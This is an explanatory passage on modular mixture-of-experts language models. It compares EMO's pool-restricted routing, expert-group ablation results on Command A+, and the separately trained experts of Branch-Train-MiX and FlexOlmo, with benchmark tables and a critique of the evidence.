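Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. The second token would normally go to expert 4, but here it has to use expert 2. Over many documents, this restriction trains experts in the same pool to handle everything in a document, including its ordinary words.

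The pool size varies at random from one document to the next. In a shorter training run with a fixed pool of 32, the model scored 33.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU with all its experts available, compared with 38.1% when the pool size varied. When the load-balancing penalty was calculated over only a few documents, it pushed tokens towards many experts while the pool rule restricted them to a few, and training became unstable. Calculating the balance over many more documents largely removed the conflict.

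The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 127 ordinary experts and one shared expert, and each token uses eight in total. The researchers trained this model and a standard one with the same architecture on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final phase. The table shows their scores in percent with every expert available.

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
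|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO is 0.8 to 1.9 points worse than the standard model on four of the five measures, though Wang, Bhagia and Min say that the two match. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the comparison uses only one model of each kind.

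To build a smaller model for a subject, the researchers ran example questions through the full model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. When they kept 25% of the experts, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. When they kept 12.5%, the losses were about 15 and 3 points. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would take the standard model to about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

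Performance with randomly chosen experts quickly fell to chance as the subset shrank, so the choice of experts mattered. A single prompt containing worked examples was enough data to find a good subset. EMO performed about equally well with either of the two ranking methods tested, while the standard model did badly with small subsets under both.

Most of the benefit came from using the pool rule throughout training. When the rule was applied to a finished standard model only in the final phase, restricting that model to 16 of its 128 experts lowered its MMLU score from 42.3% to 35.4%, while EMO's fell from 42.8% to 39.9%. Applying the rule late can therefore make a standard model somewhat more modular, but less so than EMO.

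Training with the rule made small groups of experts more useful and also changed the routing clusters. Tokens in the standard model clustered into types such as prepositions and proper names, while tokens in EMO clustered into subjects such as health and US politics. In EMO, most tokens in a document belonged to the same cluster.

### A group can be sufficient without being separable

Keeping only one group of experts tests whether the group is sufficient for a subject, but not whether the subject needs it or whether other subjects can do without it. For example, biology might work with experts 1, 2 and 3, and history with experts 3, 4 and 5. Each group is sufficient for its subject, but removing the biology group also removes expert 3 from the history group. If expert 6 is a copy of expert 1, biology may not need expert 1.

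EMO's groups must overlap in this way. The MMLU results cover 16 subject groups, each with about 32 of the 128 experts in a layer, so an expert belongs to four groups on average. Even with 16 experts per group, the average is two. Removing all the biology experts would usually remove experts that other subjects use, and only an experiment could show whether the remaining experts can replace them.

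Wang, Bhagia and Min do not report such an experiment, but they suggest disabling groups linked to gambling or adult content as a future use. In a preliminary test of retraining, they trained a 32-expert subset further and used it to replace the old versions of those experts in the full model. The full model improved but did not perform as well as the retrained subset did on its own. This is early evidence that a group of experts can be replaced, but they give no scores for the test and do not say whether performance in other domains changed.

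Other studies have removed domain-specific parts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), ablating the highest-ranked neurons for a domain within the experts caused large losses on that domain's tasks, while ablating the same number of low-ranked neurons caused small losses. But the study tested each ablated model only on the matching domain, so it gives the diagonal of the damage matrix without the effects on other domains. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a more informative design. It removes experts trained to hold hazardous knowledge, compares the effect with that of removing random experts, and scores related subjects separately from all others.

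Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, came closer to a full damage matrix for a standard model. They studied Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters, 128 ordinary experts and one shared expert. For each of six domains, they chose the 16 experts whose use rose most on that domain. They fixed these groups before any ablation, then removed each group from the router's options in every layer, so tokens could go to other experts. The table shows the rise in loss in nats. The random-experts column gives the mean rise from removing 16 random experts, plus two standard deviations.

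| Experts removed | Own domain | Random experts | Most affected other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | |

Salomone and colleagues call a group of experts modular if removing it harms its own domain more than random removal does, and harms every comparison domain at most a third as much as its own. They compared languages only with other languages and abilities only with other abilities. The groups for Arabic, Spanish and mathematics met this standard, but only the Arabic group still did after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

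The one-third limit makes the result for languages look more negative than it is. Removing the Spanish experts raised the loss by 1.29 nats on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic, while removing the Arabic experts raised it by 1.80 on Arabic and at most 0.43 on Spanish. Each removal hurt its own language by at least 0.86 nats more than the other, which is a clear double dissociation. The Spanish group's effect on Arabic is within the range for random experts, so it may come from losing any 16 experts rather than from a link between the languages.

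Whether the mathematics experts looked selective depended on the test. Removing them lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics problems and 11 points on general questions, so they did not look selective. They did look selective when the researchers instead measured the probability of the correct solutions. The accuracy losses are uncertain because the tests had only 25 mathematics problems and 80 general questions. But a short answer can remain likely even if the model can no longer work it out, so the probability measure could miss damage to reasoning that mathematics shares with general questions.

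To check their method, Salomone and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing was known to differ between languages and tasks, and found those differences again. The results they report for this check cover which experts the model uses but not what happens when those experts are removed, so they support the way the researchers choose groups more than the ablation test.

### Experts trained separately

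EMO trains all its experts together, and the groups form during training. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) instead copies a trained language model several times, trains each copy separately on a different chosen domain, and merges the copies into one mixture-of-experts model. The merged model then needs further training.

That last step makes it harder to add or remove experts later. It requires access to data from all the domains at once, and it lets the experts and the router adapt to one another. Anyone adding an expert would have to train the combined model again. Removing one would leave behind weights trained on its domain's data.

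*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoids joint training by training every new expert alongside the same frozen public expert and attention layers. The researchers first train a model on public data. Each owner of private data then builds a model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner trains one copy on the private data and keeps the other copy and the attention layers frozen. When the researchers trained experts without the frozen public expert, the experts diverged too much to combine well. Training with it gives them a common convention, which the two sign-flip networks lacked.

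The router also comes in separate pieces. Each expert has its own row of the router matrix, which starts as the average vector of documents from its domain, and the owner trains this row together with the expert. To combine experts, the researchers stack their rows into one matrix:

P = (public row, row 1, row 2, …, row n)

An expert can be added or removed by adding or deleting its feed-forward weights and its row in the router. During training, each private expert's row competes only with the public expert's, so two private experts never compete until they are in the same model. To compensate, the researchers subtract a fixed amount from each private expert's score, so the router chooses it only when its original score exceeds the public expert's by a clear margin.

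The tests used seven collections meant to resemble private data, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. Over 31 tasks, the combined model improved on the public model by a relative average of 41%, and on earlier ways of merging models by 10.1%. Part of the gain over the public model could come from size and extra training, since the largest combined model has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token. But the combined model beat a standard mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data at once, using the same amount of computation, so training separately did not reduce performance in that comparison.

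| | Branch-Train-MiX | FlexOlmo | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups come from | Chosen domains | Separate data collections | Documents, without domain labels |
| Joint training of experts | After merging | None required | Throughout |
| Shared by all experts | One merged model, trained further | Frozen attention layers and a public expert | Attention layers and a shared expert |
| Adding or withdrawing experts | Adding one requires more joint training | Add or delete an expert and its router row | Small subsets work alone, and one retrained subset went back in |

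FlexOlmo guarantees that if a newspaper, for example, withdraws its expert, no weights trained on its private articles remain. The public model may still have learned about the same events from other sources. The guarantee is clearest without an optional step that tunes all the router rows together on public documents resembling the private data. If that step was used, the remaining rows had adapted to the newspaper's expert before its withdrawal, although the tuning didn't use its private articles.

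An owner can also retrain an expert on new data against the same frozen public model and replace the old one with it, without changing any other expert's weights. But the new expert comes with a new router row, which may route tokens to it that other experts used to process, so performance in the other domains could still change.
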